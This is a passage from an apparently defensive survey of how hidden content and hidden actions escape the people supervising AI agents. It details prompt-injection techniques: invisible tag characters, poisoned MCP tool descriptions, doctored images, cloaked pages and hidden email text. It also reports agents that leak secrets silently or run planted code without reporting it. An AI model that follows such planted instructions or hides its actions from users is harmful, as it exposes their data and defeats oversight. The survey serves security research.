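One of the real projects was Vite, a tool for building websites. The approval prompt showed the exact command to install the software packages it depends on, but the installation also ran a script belonging to the project and wrote a file. A person familiar with package installation could have expected this, since such commands normally write files. In another project, an agent called a documentation tool through MCP, and the tool contacted a remote server. A person could learn that in advance only by opening a 123-byte configuration file.

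Thirty of the 40 gaps came from 60 small test cases, and the other ten came from real projects chosen because they contained the mechanisms under study, so the total doesn't show how often such gaps occur in everyday use. A further 40 test records produced no gaps. Some of the gaps would not surprise a developer, who knows that installing packages writes files. Zhang and colleagues also applied a stricter test, which requires proof that someone permitted the command and that the observed run was the permitted one. None of the 40 gaps passed it, mostly because evidence was missing.

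In another of the researchers' examples, two copies of a project used the same build command but ran different scripts. One script wrote a file. The other wrote the file and then contacted a network address, which the researchers' policy forbade. A rule based only on the command must treat both copies the same way, so it gets at least one wrong. A rule that decides partly by chance does no better, because both copies have the same odds of being allowed.

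More detail would have helped here, but only if it came from the script rather than the command. A checker that read the project's files before launch blocked the copy that used the network. But when the researchers rewrote the network script in five ways, the checker missed two of the versions.

Showing more detail also means prompting more often. On 17 workflows from projects new to the checker, its predictions reduced omitted effects from ten to three. But the policy built on those predictions asked for another approval in 17 of 18 cases. In nine of the cases that ran, it asked again even though the run had no kinds of effect beyond those the command alone implied. A more selective rule, which the researchers tried afterwards on the same data, cut the extra approvals to seven but missed two of the seven cases in which the command alone had left out an effect. Prompting before almost every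 command invites approval fatigue, so people may pay less attention to the more detailed prompts.

Even a full inspection can go out of date. Hossen (2026), in *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, looked at 20 public projects in which a file that someone might approve, such as a set of deployment instructions, relies on other files. In the projects' recent history, 542 commits changed at least one file that a run would read, and 296 of those (55%) left the approved file unchanged. These were ordinary edits. The share would be lower in simpler projects, because Hossen chose ones whose files depend on one another.

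Hossen then showed what a hostile edit could do. In one project, a change outside the approved file gave the deployed software permission to write to a storage area. In another, a one-line change reduced the number of human approvals required for high-risk changes from one to zero. A check on the approved file accepted both. Standing permissions are especially exposed, because "always allow" rules in Claude Code and Codex match the text of a command and ignore the contents of the files behind it. (The definition of an MCP tool can change after approval too.)

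Wang's tests and Hossen's need different remedies. A check for later changes would not have caught Wang's Git hook, which was in place before the agent received its permission. Hossen's edits came after approval, so even a thorough inspection at the time of approval would have missed them. To cover both cases, the software has to show the person the relevant files and then make sure those versions are the ones that run.

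Working out which files are relevant is difficult. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to list them, and in 59 of 62 runs the list covered every file that a manual audit had identified. Two of the other three lists, both for a deployment that creates cloud resources, omitted every file that describes those resources. Nothing in these two lists distinguished them from the others. An approval prompt that displays an agent's own list could therefore look complete while omitting the most important files.

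### When permitted steps add up to something forbidden

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure that can occur even when every call runs exactly as approved and starts no unexpected code. A user asks an agent to reconcile a company's supplier invoices and send only summary totals to the external auditor. The agent reads a vendor's note in which an attacker has planted instructions. Following those instructions, it copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks permission to send the file to the auditor.

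The prompt describes that step accurately and completely. The agent is allowed to use the email tool, the user has approved the auditor as a recipient, and an auditor would expect a file called "report". If the user clicks "Allow", the auditor receives the raw data that the user had said to leave out.

Hossain and colleagues call this a *cumulative authorization failure*, in which an action that is permitted on its own completes a workflow that the user forbade. They contrast it with a local violation, which a person can recognise from the proposed action alone, such as sending the file to a prohibited recipient. In the invoice case, no single step is clearly wrong. The agent has to read the raw rows to reconcile the invoices, and it might have a good reason to copy them into a working file. The user asked it to send the auditor a file. A person can recognise the violation only by connecting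 the rows, the file and the user's original restriction.

Showing the exact arguments in the prompt would not help, since they would only confirm the file name and the auditor's address. A complete log would show the necessary facts, but the user would have to notice that one line, perhaps ten steps back, determines what this attachment contains. A preview of the attachment would probably have been enough here, because raw invoice rows are easy to recognise, but it would be less useful if the agent had reworked the data until its origin was no longer obvious. The prompt could instead show the restriction beside a statement that the attachment came from raw invoice rows, which is roughly what the interface designed by Hossain and colleagues does.

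The software can produce such a statement only if it records where each file came from. The same researchers built a monitor that records this history and tested it on 80 cumulative violations. It detected 69 of them, but only 16 without its record of earlier steps, so the missing history was a problem for software as well as for people.

This failure can happen without an attacker. In *Local Allow, Global Deny*, Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a calendar task in which each disclosure was permissible on its own, but the user's consent also limited the total. An agent running on Qwen3-30B exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the task's purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total prevented every violation and blocked no legitimate actions in the control runs. Gemma-4, another model, never exceeded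 the limit, so the failure rate depends on the model.

In that task the whole violation occurs within one run, so a careful enough reader could find it in the log. Pandey and colleagues also describe a kind of violation that can't be found in the log of any single run. A user lets a scheduling assistant share when they are free, but not why they are busy. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers 10 o'clock. In another, the calendar has the same free and busy slots, but the busy one is a confidential job interview, and the assistant offers 11 o'clock. Both times are free and both offers are permissible. But if the reason for the busy slot changed the offer, the offer leaks information about that reason.

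The assistant breaks the rule that two runs with the same purpose and the same authorised information must disclose the same things. A single run can't break this rule, because the rule compares two runs. A monitor that checks one run at a time and never raises a false alarm must therefore let every run through, including both runs in a pair that breaks the rule. This is true whether the monitor is a simple rule, a language model or a person reading a perfect prompt.

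The researchers asked nine language models to judge the scheduling example one action at a time. Eight never blocked it in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked it three times, about as often as it blocked harmless behaviour. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the problem every time and the other did so in 17 of 30 trials. The example is artificial, and the two offers could also differ because of a harmless way of choosing between free slots. The researchers found no leak in 80 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the scheduling assistant.

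The user couldn't catch such a leak even with every detail of the current run. The developer can compare runs, accept some false alarms, or have the assistant write the offer without seeing why the other slots are busy. If the assistant sees only which slots are free, its choice can't depend on those reasons.

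## Content the model reads but the person cannot see

An attacker can hide an instruction from the person supervising an agent while leaving it readable to the model. The person may then watch every action the agent takes without realising that the attacker asked for one of them.

A model can read content the person cannot see because separate software prepares content for the screen and for the model. A mail program displays an email according to its formatting codes and leaves out anything they hide. An assistant that summarises the same email may give the model the underlying text, including the hidden parts. Tool descriptions, images and web pages also reach the person and the model by different routes. The two versions can differ even when both programs work correctly.

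### Characters with no visible form

Computers store text as numbers, using a standard called Unicode in nearly all software. Unicode gives each character a number, and a font supplies the shape to draw for it. Some characters have no shape, including the tag characters, a group with an invisible counterpart for every letter, digit and punctuation mark on an English keyboard. The group was meant for marking the language of a passage, a use that is now largely obsolete (Microsoft, 2026). Tag characters are still used in the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales, where a sequence of invisible letters after a plain flag determines which flag appears.

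A sentence written in tag characters is invisible on most screens. The software that feeds text to a model doesn't display it, but splits it into *tokens*, the small units a model works with, and tag characters are processed like any others. Some models, including Claude, can read the hidden sentence and may follow instructions in it. Security researchers call this technique ASCII smuggling, after an older standard for English characters.

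Coding agents have followed instructions in such text in demonstrations. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, a security blog post, describes how Sourcegraph's agent Amp treated invisible characters as instructions until the company fixed the flaw. The blog's author found the same weakness in Amazon's coding assistant and reported it on July 5, 2025. *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection* recommends that Amazon strip or neutralise tag characters before processing any input.

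Criminals have since sent tag characters by the million, mostly to get phishing emails past filters. Microsoft had written a search rule to find hidden AI instructions in email, and had to adjust it because it kept matching the three flags. On February 8, 2026, the rule matched about 21,000 messages. The next day it matched more than 1.3 million, and heavy use continued on weekdays until mid-May. The messages that Microsoft examined were phishing emails about business loans and contained no hidden instructions. The senders had put an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding", so a person saw the normal word while a filter searching for it might find only two fragments.

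In this campaign, the software misread messages that people saw correctly. The campaign had little effect on Microsoft's own filter, which flagged over 99% of the messages by other signs, such as the sender's reputation. The filter can also take a picture of a message and read the words from it, so that it analyses what the recipient would see. This defence works against hidden instructions too.

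### Tool descriptions at the moment of approval

An MCP server sends the user's agent a name, a description and a list of inputs for each tool it offers. The agent's software shows some of this to the user once, when it asks for permission to connect, and gives all of it to the model on every turn. Rashidi (2026) points out in *Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* that the protocol does not require the two versions to match. A hostile server can therefore send the model instructions that the user may never see.

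Rashidi built such a server and tried eight techniques against a real MCP connection. The techniques put text in five places: the tool's description, its input definitions, its name, its error messages, and a description that changes after the user has approved it. A simple filter checked each technique and flagged text that contained both a phrase typical of commands, such as "you must", and a sensitive term, such as "password". A second program stood in for the approval screen. With all eight techniques, the text reached the material that an agent passes to its model.

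| What the server did | Passed the filter | Invisible to the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Put a plain instruction in a tool's description | No | No |
| Used one tool's description to change how the model uses another, trusted tool | No | No |
| Wrote the instruction in tag characters | Yes | Yes |
| Asked for secrets in the note explaining an input | Yes | No |
| Made a dangerous setting the default | Yes | No |
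| Gave its tool the name of a trusted one | Yes | No |
| Put an instruction in an error message | No | No |
| Changed the description after approval | No | No |

Four techniques passed the filter. One offered a tool with a harmless name and description for checking that the user's session was still valid. The note on its only input said to include the full conversation, with any passwords or access keys, so that the session could be "cryptographically verified". The filter missed this instruction because it was worded more like documentation than an order. A person who opened the note could still have seen the instruction, but when tag characters were used to hide text, the reviewer saw only the words "Formats code neatly."

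That last result was almost inevitable, because Rashidi's stand-in for the approval screen deletes invisible characters, including any instruction made of them. No people took part, and Rashidi tested protocol libraries and a representative filter, not the approval screens of actual products. Rashidi knows of no mainstream MCP product that marks these characters on screen, but did not survey the products. The study also ran no language model, so it measures only whether the text arrives, not whether a model obeys it.

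The seven visible techniques might work better in practice than the table suggests. Rashidi counts an instruction as visible if it uses ordinary letters, but some products show the names of tools without their descriptions. An error message can't appear on the approval screen, because it arrives after the user has approved the server and the agent has called the tool.

A server can hide instructions without invisible characters by changing a tool's description after it has been approved. In Rashidi's test, the server offered a tool that lists the files in a folder and described it accurately. The user's side approved it. When the software asked for the list of tools again, the server returned the same name with a longer description, which included instructions for the model to read the user's cloud credentials first, pass them to another tool and keep this from the user. The model received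 the new text without a second approval.

An MCP server can send a message announcing that its tools have changed. The message is meant to make the agent's software fetch the new list, not ask the user for approval again, and a dishonest server can omit it. Rashidi reports that none of the eight techniques forced a new approval. Only one of them changed anything after approval, so the finding is narrower than it sounds, but it does identify a missing requirement in the protocol. Three Python libraries for building MCP servers gave the same results on every technique, though two of them come from the same official toolkit and so are not fully independent.

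Developers can fix both faults in their own products. The software can store a *hash* (a short fingerprint calculated from the exact text) of the approved definition and ask the user to approve it again if the hash changes. Package managers, which install software components, already check for substitutions this way. The approval screen can expose invisible characters by showing a placeholder for anything its font can't draw, as web browsers do, or the software can reject any definition that contains them.

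A product needs both fixes, as it does for the files behind an approved command, because a hash check alone would accept a description that contained invisible instructions from the start.

### Images that change when software shrinks them

Many AI products shrink large images before the model receives them to save computing power, while the user normally sees the original. An attacker can make an image that looks harmless at full size but contains instructions that become legible when it is shrunk.

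Suppose the software reduces a picture from 3,000 pixels across to 300, with the height in proportion. Each pixel in the small version replaces a ten-by-ten block in the original. The simplest method copies one of the block's 100 pixels. Bicubic interpolation, which gives smoother results, calculates a weighted average of 16 nearby pixels. Either way, an attacker who knows the method can change only the few pixels it uses. A person looking at the full-size picture sees mostly unchanged pixels, but the small version depends on the changed ones.

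Researchers discovered this weakness in computer vision systems in 2017, according to Lohn (2020) in *Downscaling Attack and Defense*. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) notes that the attacker needs to know only the shrinking method and the final size. In computer vision systems, the usual harm was a wrong label, such as one kind of object mistaken for another. A language model with tools can read a sentence in the hidden image and act on it.

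In August 2025, the security company Trail of Bits showed how to hide text in the dark areas of a picture (*Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems*, 2025). Shrinking the picture turned the dark background red and left the letters black, so the words stood out. In the main demonstration, the user gave such a picture to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, which sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address.

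The agent didn't ask for permission, because the researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that links different applications, using a default configuration that approves every tool call. The theft depended on that setting. An approval prompt would at least have given the user a chance to question why opening a picture involved sending an email.

The hidden text also reached the model through Gemini's website and programming interface, Google Assistant on an Android phone, the AI product Genspark, and Vertex AI Studio, Google's workspace for developers. Vertex AI Studio displayed the full-size picture even though the model received the small one, so what the user saw was falsely reassuring. The attack takes some preparation because products shrink images in different ways. The researchers had to send each product test patterns, such as checkerboards and concentric circles, to work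 out its method.

Trail of Bits recommends that products limit upload size rather than shrink images. If a product does transform an image, it should show the user a preview of exactly what the model will receive, even in a command-line tool. A preview would have exposed the red-and-black text to anyone who looked. It would help much less when an agent collects pictures from web pages with nobody watching. Trail of Bits considers it a stronger defence to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can set off a sensitive tool call.

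Switching to area scaling, a shrinking method that the 2023 study lists as a preventive measure, may also help. It averages all the pixels in each block, so an attacker would have to alter far more of the picture. However, Trail of Bits advises against relying on the choice of method, since attacks aren't limited to the three common methods it tested.

These attacks were demonstrations, and Trail of Bits announced no vendor fixes when it published them. Later research has made the attack more practical. *Chameleon* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly adjusts the picture based on the target model's responses. It succeeded in 84.5% of attempts, compared with an average of 32.1% for pictures prepared without that feedback. A talk at the security conference Black Hat Europe, also titled *Weaponizing Image Scaling Against Production AI Systems*, extended the concern to audio conversion.

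Researchers still considered the problem open in November 2026. *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) proposes a strict measure that counts an attack only if the model finds an instruction in the resized picture but not in the original. This separates true display gaps from small or faint text that an attentive person could have read in the original.

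### Web pages that depend on who is asking

A website can send an agent a page that never appears on the user's screen in any form, whereas a user who receives a doctored image at least has the file.

Programs that request web pages normally identify themselves with a short text called a user-agent string, and several AI companies publish the strings their agents use. A website may also recognise an agent by traces of automation software or by its connection from a data centre. The site can then send the agent a different page from the one a person would see at the same address. This is called *cloaking*, an old trick for showing search engines one page and people another.

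Zychlinski (2025), in *A Whole New World*, tested cloaking with a small site of documentation for programmers. People who opened the page saw the documentation, but when the coding agent Cursor opened it, the site first required a private key stored on the user's computer, as though the agent had to log in. The attack worked with all three models tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, although Zychlinski doesn't give the number of trials. The site was designed to return the real documentation afterwards, so that the agent could finish its task and the user would have no reason to be suspicious.

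A cloaked page can mislead a model with false claims alone, without any planted instructions. The security company SPLX built test sites that detected visits from OpenAI's Atlas browser, ChatGPT and Perplexity. SPLX warns in *OpenAI’s new browser Atlas falls for AI-targeted Cloaking Attack* (2025) that the method could distort hiring decisions and product recommendations. In one test, described by Stan Ventures, people saw a fictional designer's professional website, while Atlas received a version full of negative claims and repeated them as fact. A filter for planted instructions would not have caught this version, because it contained only false claims. A user who opened the site to check the summary would have found no source for the claims and might have blamed the model for inventing them.

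Both of those were demonstrations, but at least one large publisher now sends agents different pages as part of its business. Lane (2026), in *How Time Serves Ads to AI Agents*, requested articles from Time magazine's website while posing as various visitors. An ordinary browser received the usual page, while agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Perplexity received a plain-text version. About a quarter of the plain-text pages included an advertisement that was not on the page people see.

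This isn't an attack, and Time labels the advertisements as sponsored and names the advertiser. On the pages that had one, the advertisement came before the article and made up between 41% and 70% of the document. One promoted a bank, partly through questions that people might ask an assistant, such as which banks charge no cash-machine fees. Lane worries about systems that divide a page into passages and retrieve only some of them. A passage from the middle of the advertisement would come from Time's address but lack the sponsorship label.

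Scrunch (2026) sells separate web pages for AI agents and reports that its customers include very large businesses. A site may have good reasons to send an agent a simpler page, so a difference between the agent's version and the person's does not prove bad intent.

An outsider can look for cloaking by requesting the same page while posing as several kinds of visitor and comparing the results, which the open-source program tirith does automatically. This comparison can wrongly suggest cloaking. Lane's first attempt indicated that Time was blocking several agents, but a second program got through under the same names. Time's defences had apparently reacted to the way the first program set up its connection. A comparison can also miss cloaking if a site recognises agents by something other than the name they give.

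No single company can fix this, because each site's owner decides what to send. Zychlinski suggests that agents vary their identifying details to blend in with ordinary visitors. That would make cloaking harder, but it would also remove the honest identification that site owners use to decide which automated visitors to admit. Zychlinski also suggests letting a component with few permissions read the page and pass only structured data to a second component that makes decisions. This could have kept the request for a private key from reaching the second component. It would not have corrected the false claims about the designer, because those would fit into structured data.

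### Hidden text in summarized email

Email summaries are an especially useful target because people request them to avoid reading the email. *Phishing For Gemini* (Figueroa, July 2025) describes a flaw that a researcher reported in Google's Gemini assistant. The attacker adds an instruction to an email in white text or at font size zero, so the recipient sees only blank space. When the recipient clicks "Summarize this email", Gemini reads the hidden text and ends its summary by warning that the recipient's password has been stolen and giving a phone number to call.

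The warning seems to come from Google. The email contains no link or attachment to arouse suspicion, and even a user who distrusts strangers' emails may trust the assistant. The security company Permiso later got similar results with Microsoft's Copilot, whose summaries reproduced a false security alert in the assistant's own voice and layout (Underhill, *Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot*, March 2026).

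Google said in response to the Gemini report that it had updated its models to recognise such tricks and block phishing links, according to Android Authority's *Beware! Research shows Gmail's AI email summaries can be hacked* (2025). Tom's Guide reported that Google had no evidence that anyone had used the method in a real attack. The update may well have stopped this example, but Figueroa notes that people had reported similar attacks on Gemini in 2024 and that the technique still worked after Google's earlier countermeasures.

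Hidden text can replace a summary as well as add to it. ReversingLabs describes a test by the security company Forcepoint in which hidden text instructed the assistant to ignore the visible message, summarise the hidden one instead and mention neither the instruction nor the original. The assistant received 1,009 characters, of which the user could see 537. Software can compare these two counts before it produces a summary. A large difference would be a reason to tell the user that the summary drew on text they can't see, though it wouldn't prove an attack.

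Real attackers first used hidden text to try to get past AI security software. SC Media's *Malicious email with prompt injection targets AI-based scanners* describes an email from September 2025 that posed as an invoice from Booking.com. Its hidden text told any language model to classify the message as harmless. As late as June 2026, Scholten and Filar (2026) wrote in *Adversarial prompt injection payload for evading AI-based detection* that attempts to fool security tools accounted for almost all the prompt injection that their company, Sublime Security, was seeing in real email.

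By October, security companies were also finding attacks on people's AI assistants. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a campaign analysed by the security company Barracuda. The visible part of the email offered a password-protected attachment. The hidden part could make an assistant present the email as legitimate or urgent, in case the recipient had overlooked it. Barracuda also described an invoice whose hidden text told the assistant to add a false "priority action" changing a supplier's payment details. The company did not say how widespread the campaign was.

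*Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a more ambitious attempt, which Sublime Security observed on October 22. Attackers emailed invoices for about $88,000 to companies' financial controllers, posing as the head of each controller's own company. They hid an instruction to AI agents in two ways, writing it in tag characters and placing those inside text formatted to be invisible. The instruction was to forward the email and its attachment, unchanged, to what looked like an accounts-payable address at the same company. If an agent did so, the people who pay bills could receive the invoice from a colleague's mailbox, which might make it more convincing.

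Sublime tried the message on several models. Some never mentioned the hidden text, some included it in their summaries, and some recognised the attack and recommended reporting it. These tests don't show whether any recipient's agent forwarded an invoice, but they suggest that the same email may be harmless in one company and dangerous in another, depending on which model reads it and what that model has permission to do.

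Barracuda and Figueroa both recommend removing hidden text before the model reads an email, but it is difficult to decide what counts as hidden. White letters disappear on a white background but show clearly on a blue one, so a rule that looks only for white text will remove some visible text and miss some hidden text. A filter that reads the words from a picture of the message, as Microsoft's can, doesn't need a list of every hiding method, provided that nothing shrinks the picture first.

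Barracuda also wants a person to approve payments and changes to suppliers' details. Sublime Security's *Shut down prompt injection attacks targeting AI email agents and tools* likewise advises human confirmation for sensitive actions, and acknowledges that prompt injection has no complete technical solution. Both companies sell email security, but the advice is sensible. For the fake invoice, though, a confirmation prompt that showed only the request to forward an email to accounts payable would look like routine office work. It would help the controller more if it also showed that the request came from text they couldn't see.

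## Actions that run without appearing in the interface

Even a misleading approval prompt shows the user something. In the GhostApproval tests, two coding assistants changed files before asking for approval, but both then showed the user the change. Other actions leave the user with nothing to question. They may run inside a tool whose code isn't visible to the user or the model, or as a side effect of an ordinary web request. The interface may reduce them to a one-line count, and the audit log an administrator checks months later may omit them.

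### Code inside a tool

An MCP tool contains a description that the model reads and code that runs when the tool is called. *When MCP Servers Attack* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that neither the model nor the application around it normally sees the code. A weather tool could therefore return an accurate forecast while copying files from the user's computer. The trace would show the weather request and the forecast, but not the copying.

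The researchers built malicious servers for 12 kinds of attack. They tested most of them on ten combinations of three applications (Claude Desktop, Cursor and one of their own) and five models. The server with harmful code inside a tool succeeded in all 15 attempts on each combination. The model only had to call the tool for its advertised purpose, so a more careful model would not have helped. Results varied more for attacks that had to persuade the model. With GPT-4o, for example, a misleading tool description worked every time in the researchers' own application and never in Cursor, mainly because Cursor gives the model different standing instructions.

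A server installed on the user's computer can also act before the model calls any of its tools. Its start-up code runs as soon as the application launches it, and most applications launch every registered server each time they start. The trace has no tool call to record at that point.

Some hidden work uses the user's own model. MCP's *sampling* feature lets a server request text from the user's model while a tool is running. This is useful for tools that need a language model, but a dishonest server owner can use it to get free work. In Zhao and colleagues' example, a tool that offers to write poems also has the user's model draft advertisements for the server owner's product, and the user bears the cost of both.

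Zhao and colleagues want applications to show users every tool call with its inputs and outputs. This would help expose a restaurant-booking tool that requests medical records, but not the deceptive weather tool, whose inputs and outputs look normal. Someone would have to inspect the weather tool's code, which is possible if the server runs on the user's computer but usually not if it runs on the server owner's computer.

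Automatic scanners can do some of this inspection. The researchers generated 120 malicious servers and ran two scanners on them. mcp-scan, which concentrates on tool descriptions, flagged only four servers. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard, which uses a language model to read the source code, caught seven of the ten servers with harmful tool code. Each of its scans took about ten minutes and cost about 50 cents. Today's models would probably do better, but even a perfect scan covers only the version scanned, and some servers' installation instructions set the computer to fetch the newest version at every launch. The researchers also advise running local servers with as few permissions as possible, which limits the damage even if nobody has understood the code.

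### Data that leaves during a routine task

An agent can send private data to an attacker while giving the user a good answer. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) studied assistants that automatically fetch a preview of any link in the conversation. The preview can include a page's title and a description that visitors don't normally see, and an attacker can put instructions in either.

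Researchers at eBay gave their agent a secret key and asked it to summarise a web page. The page contained planted instructions to send the key to an outside address. The agent sent data there in 423 of 480 runs (88%). In 95% of these, its reply to the user showed no sign of the transfer. In 120 runs with harmless pages, it never contacted that address.

The set-up favoured the attacker because the agent ran on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, with the key in plain view and almost no standing instructions. The 88% figure is therefore a poor guide to current products. The failure of the replies to mention the web requests is easier to generalise, because a model can leave them out without lying. The user asked for a summary and received one, and that task doesn't call for a list of web requests.

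In half the runs, the planted instructions were for the agent to split the data into four pieces and send them separately, so that a filter looking for a complete key might miss them. The agent leaked data in 60% to 90% of these runs, depending on where the instructions were and how they reached it, compared with at least 97% when it sent everything at once. The researchers also report that secret data appeared in the first request in 26% of the split runs and in the first three requests in 16%. By their own definition, the second figure can't be lower than the first, so at least one must be wrong. The leak counts don't depend on either figure.

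Warnings to the model gave limited protection. In a separate test of 30 runs per defence, an instruction never to obey web content reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to 67%. Labelling the web text as untrusted made no difference alone, but combining the two reduced the rate to 57%. A list of permitted web addresses, enforced by software outside the model, blocked every attempt. However, the attacker's address was not on that list, and a real attacker might send the data through a permitted site.

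Lan and colleagues doubt that asking users to approve every web request would work, partly because users generally can't tell whether a request described as a connection check really is one.

Unlike the hidden code in a tool, this transfer starts with a tool call, so a complete trace would contain it. The user could find the address and the data there, but would need a reason to look.

### A correct log with a hidden cause

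Even someone who reads the whole trace may not be able to tell why an action happened. *MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies *implicit tool poisoning*, in which an attacker's tool influences the agent without ever running. The tool's description contains instructions about a different, trusted tool, which the agent then uses to do something the user didn't request.

In the researchers' illustration, a user asks an agent to read a file, and the agent uses a legitimate file-writing tool to change a login key. The log would correctly show a call to the file-writing tool and none to the attacker's tool, because the agent never called it. An investigator might reasonably blame the model or the company that made the file-writing tool.

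Rashidi had shown that instructions of this kind reach the model. Li and colleagues measured how often models follow them. Across 12 model settings, the agent made the call the attacker wanted in 7% to 84% of its valid responses. Switching on step-by-step reasoning made the attack more effective against the Qwen3 models. The models are old, so these rates are a poor guide to how current ones behave. AI-Infra-Guard, the better of the two scanners in Zhao and colleagues' tests, flagged at most 1% of the poisoned descriptions.

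A log would be more useful here if it recorded where the instructions behind each tool call came from. Lan and colleagues suggest a version of *taint tracking*, a technique from older software security. The software would mark text from outside sources, along with any tool call that the text influenced. It could then block a marked call, ask the user about it or record it for later. Lan and colleagues didn't build this, and it would be hard to do well because software can't easily tell which passage in the model's context led to which call.

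### Tool calls that the interface collapses

Sometimes the harness has a complete record, but its designers choose to show only part of it. In early 2026, Claude Code's default display began to summarize file reads and searches with lines such as "Read 3 files" and "Searched for 1 pattern", without naming the files or showing the pattern.

Many developers objected, and Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, explained the decision on the forum Hacker News in February. He wrote that the first version could work unattended for less than 30 seconds before it went wrong, while the current one often ran for minutes, hours or days. Users had complained about how much output this produced. A terminal window has little space, and some terminals draw text very slowly. Anthropic had tested the shorter display internally for over a month, and Cherny said that most users preferred it but that the company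 had "missed the mark for a subset of our users".

One critic, a technology chief who works across a large codebase, explained that the word "payment" might appear in several unrelated parts of it. Seeing which files the agent opened in the first few seconds showed whether it had started in the right place. Other critics used the file names to interrupt the agent early and correct it. One questioned the use of knowing that Claude had read two files.

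Cherny answered that users could turn on "verbose mode", which Anthropic had changed to show file names without most of the other detail. Several users still found it too wordy. One, who relies on a screen reader, explained that sighted people can skim past extra text but a screen reader speaks every line. This user had to choose between "no information" and "all information", and asked for a single setting to restore the names.

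A display that prints everything can hide an important line as effectively as one that omits it, which is how Checkmarx's padded approval prompts worked. But a count such as "Read 3 files" is a poor summary for security purposes, because it is the same whether the third file contains source code or passwords. An attacker who steers the agent to a sensitive file therefore doesn't need to alter the display.

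*Show File in Collapsed Read*, the documentation for an unofficial modification, notes that Claude Code already had the file names and showed them while it was reading, then dropped them when the line collapsed. The modification offers a compromise by keeping up to three names on the collapsed line. For more than three files, it shows the last file's name and the number of others.

Anthropic has kept the general approach, and its current documentation describes tool results that stay collapsed until the user clicks on them. According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, pressing Ctrl+O opens a detailed transcript. According to another version of the guide, several calls to an outside tool appear by default as one line, such as "Called slack 3 times". An optional "focus view" hides even more, leaving only the user's last message, a one-line summary of the tools and the final response. Similarly,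 according to goose's *Adjusting Tool Output Verbosity*, the agent's desktop application shows only the name of each tool by default, a setting meant for people who care mainly about results.

Anthropic has also added features that help some of the people who objected. In July it announced a screen-reader mode that replaces the visual layout with plain text, as Agentpedia's *Claude Code Screen Reader Mode* describes. Another option, called "You should know" and off by default, has a second agent reread the conversation and point out something the user may have missed. The second agent uses the same model. It can notice an odd step in the conversation, but it can't open files to check what is on the disk.

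Some omissions were clearly unintended. On November 3, Anthropic added a notice for when Claude Code's automatic permission check returns no answer about a subagent's tool call, which "used to leave nothing in the main view". On October 31, it had fixed a bug that made cloud sessions cancel a form from an MCP server without showing it to the user.

Other changes deliberately reduce what the user sees. Since November 9, Claude Code has shown no permission prompt for tool calls made by "mods", a kind of add-on, even if the user's rules require one. Rules that forbid a call still apply. In two of the more permissive modes, mods that Claude has written also turn on without a prompt.

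### Audit logs with missing entries

Companies keep audit logs to establish later who opened which file. The logs can help show whether an employee who left for a competitor copied documents first, and a hospital may be legally required to record access to patient data. When an AI assistant opens files for people, the log has to record that access too.

Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes a fault that for a time made the audit log for Microsoft 365 Copilot unreliable. Normally, if a user asked Copilot to summarise a file, the log recorded that Copilot had opened it on the user's behalf. But if the user asked for a summary that didn't include a link to the file, the log didn't show which file Copilot had read.

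Zack Korman, of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed the problem by chance on July 4, 2025, while testing a product that used the log. He concluded that ordinary users could trigger it by accident. A dishonest employee could trigger it on purpose with one extra sentence. Based only on the symptoms, Microsoft's software may have taken the file names from the links in Copilot's answer instead of recording each file as Copilot opened it.

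Microsoft told Korman that a full fix would arrive on August 17. It rated the flaw "important", one level below "critical", and declined to list it in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities because customers didn't have to install anything. It also told him it didn't plan to notify customers. Korman later learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier.

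The repair appears to have worked. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* reports that the log again contains details of the files Copilot consults. But Pistachio warns that any organisation that used Copilot before August 18, 2025 may have incomplete logs. Microsoft's silence matters because customers who received the fix automatically still needed to know that a missing entry in an older log doesn't prove that nobody read the file.

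### Planted code that agents ran and rarely reported

*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, October 2026) tested whether a person could learn what had happened from an agent's final report or from the files it left behind. The experiment used a weakness in how the programming language Python finds *modules*, which are files of ready-made code. Python may search the current folder before its own library, so if a file in that folder has the same name as a standard module, Python can run that file instead. Programmers call this *module shadowing*.

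Each agent received a one-sentence request to process some data, and a folder containing the data file and a planted Python file. The planted file had the same name as a standard module and contained no instructions to the model. When Python loaded it, the planted file wrote a marker file to the disk and then passed on everything from the real module, so the task continued normally.

In the direct condition, the planted file replaced a module that agents commonly load by name. In the indirect condition, it replaced one that other libraries load for them. The researchers ran each of the 15 models three times per condition in the same simple harness.

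| What happened | Direct (45 trials) | Indirect (45 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote code that loaded the module by name | 41 | 8 |
| The agent read the planted file before any of its code ran | 40 | 40 |
| The agent identified the shadowing by the time the code first ran, or at any point if it never ran | 22 | 7 |
| The planted code ran | 23 | 39 |

The planted code ran in 62 of the 90 trials. Reading the file did little to prevent this, since the code still ran in 59 of the 80 trials in which the agent read it first. The code ran less often when the agent explicitly identified the shadowing, but it still ran in 10 of those 29 trials. In three of those ten, the code first ran when the agent deliberately tested the file. In another, Qwen3.8-Max wrote that it should not run the file and then used a library that loaded it.

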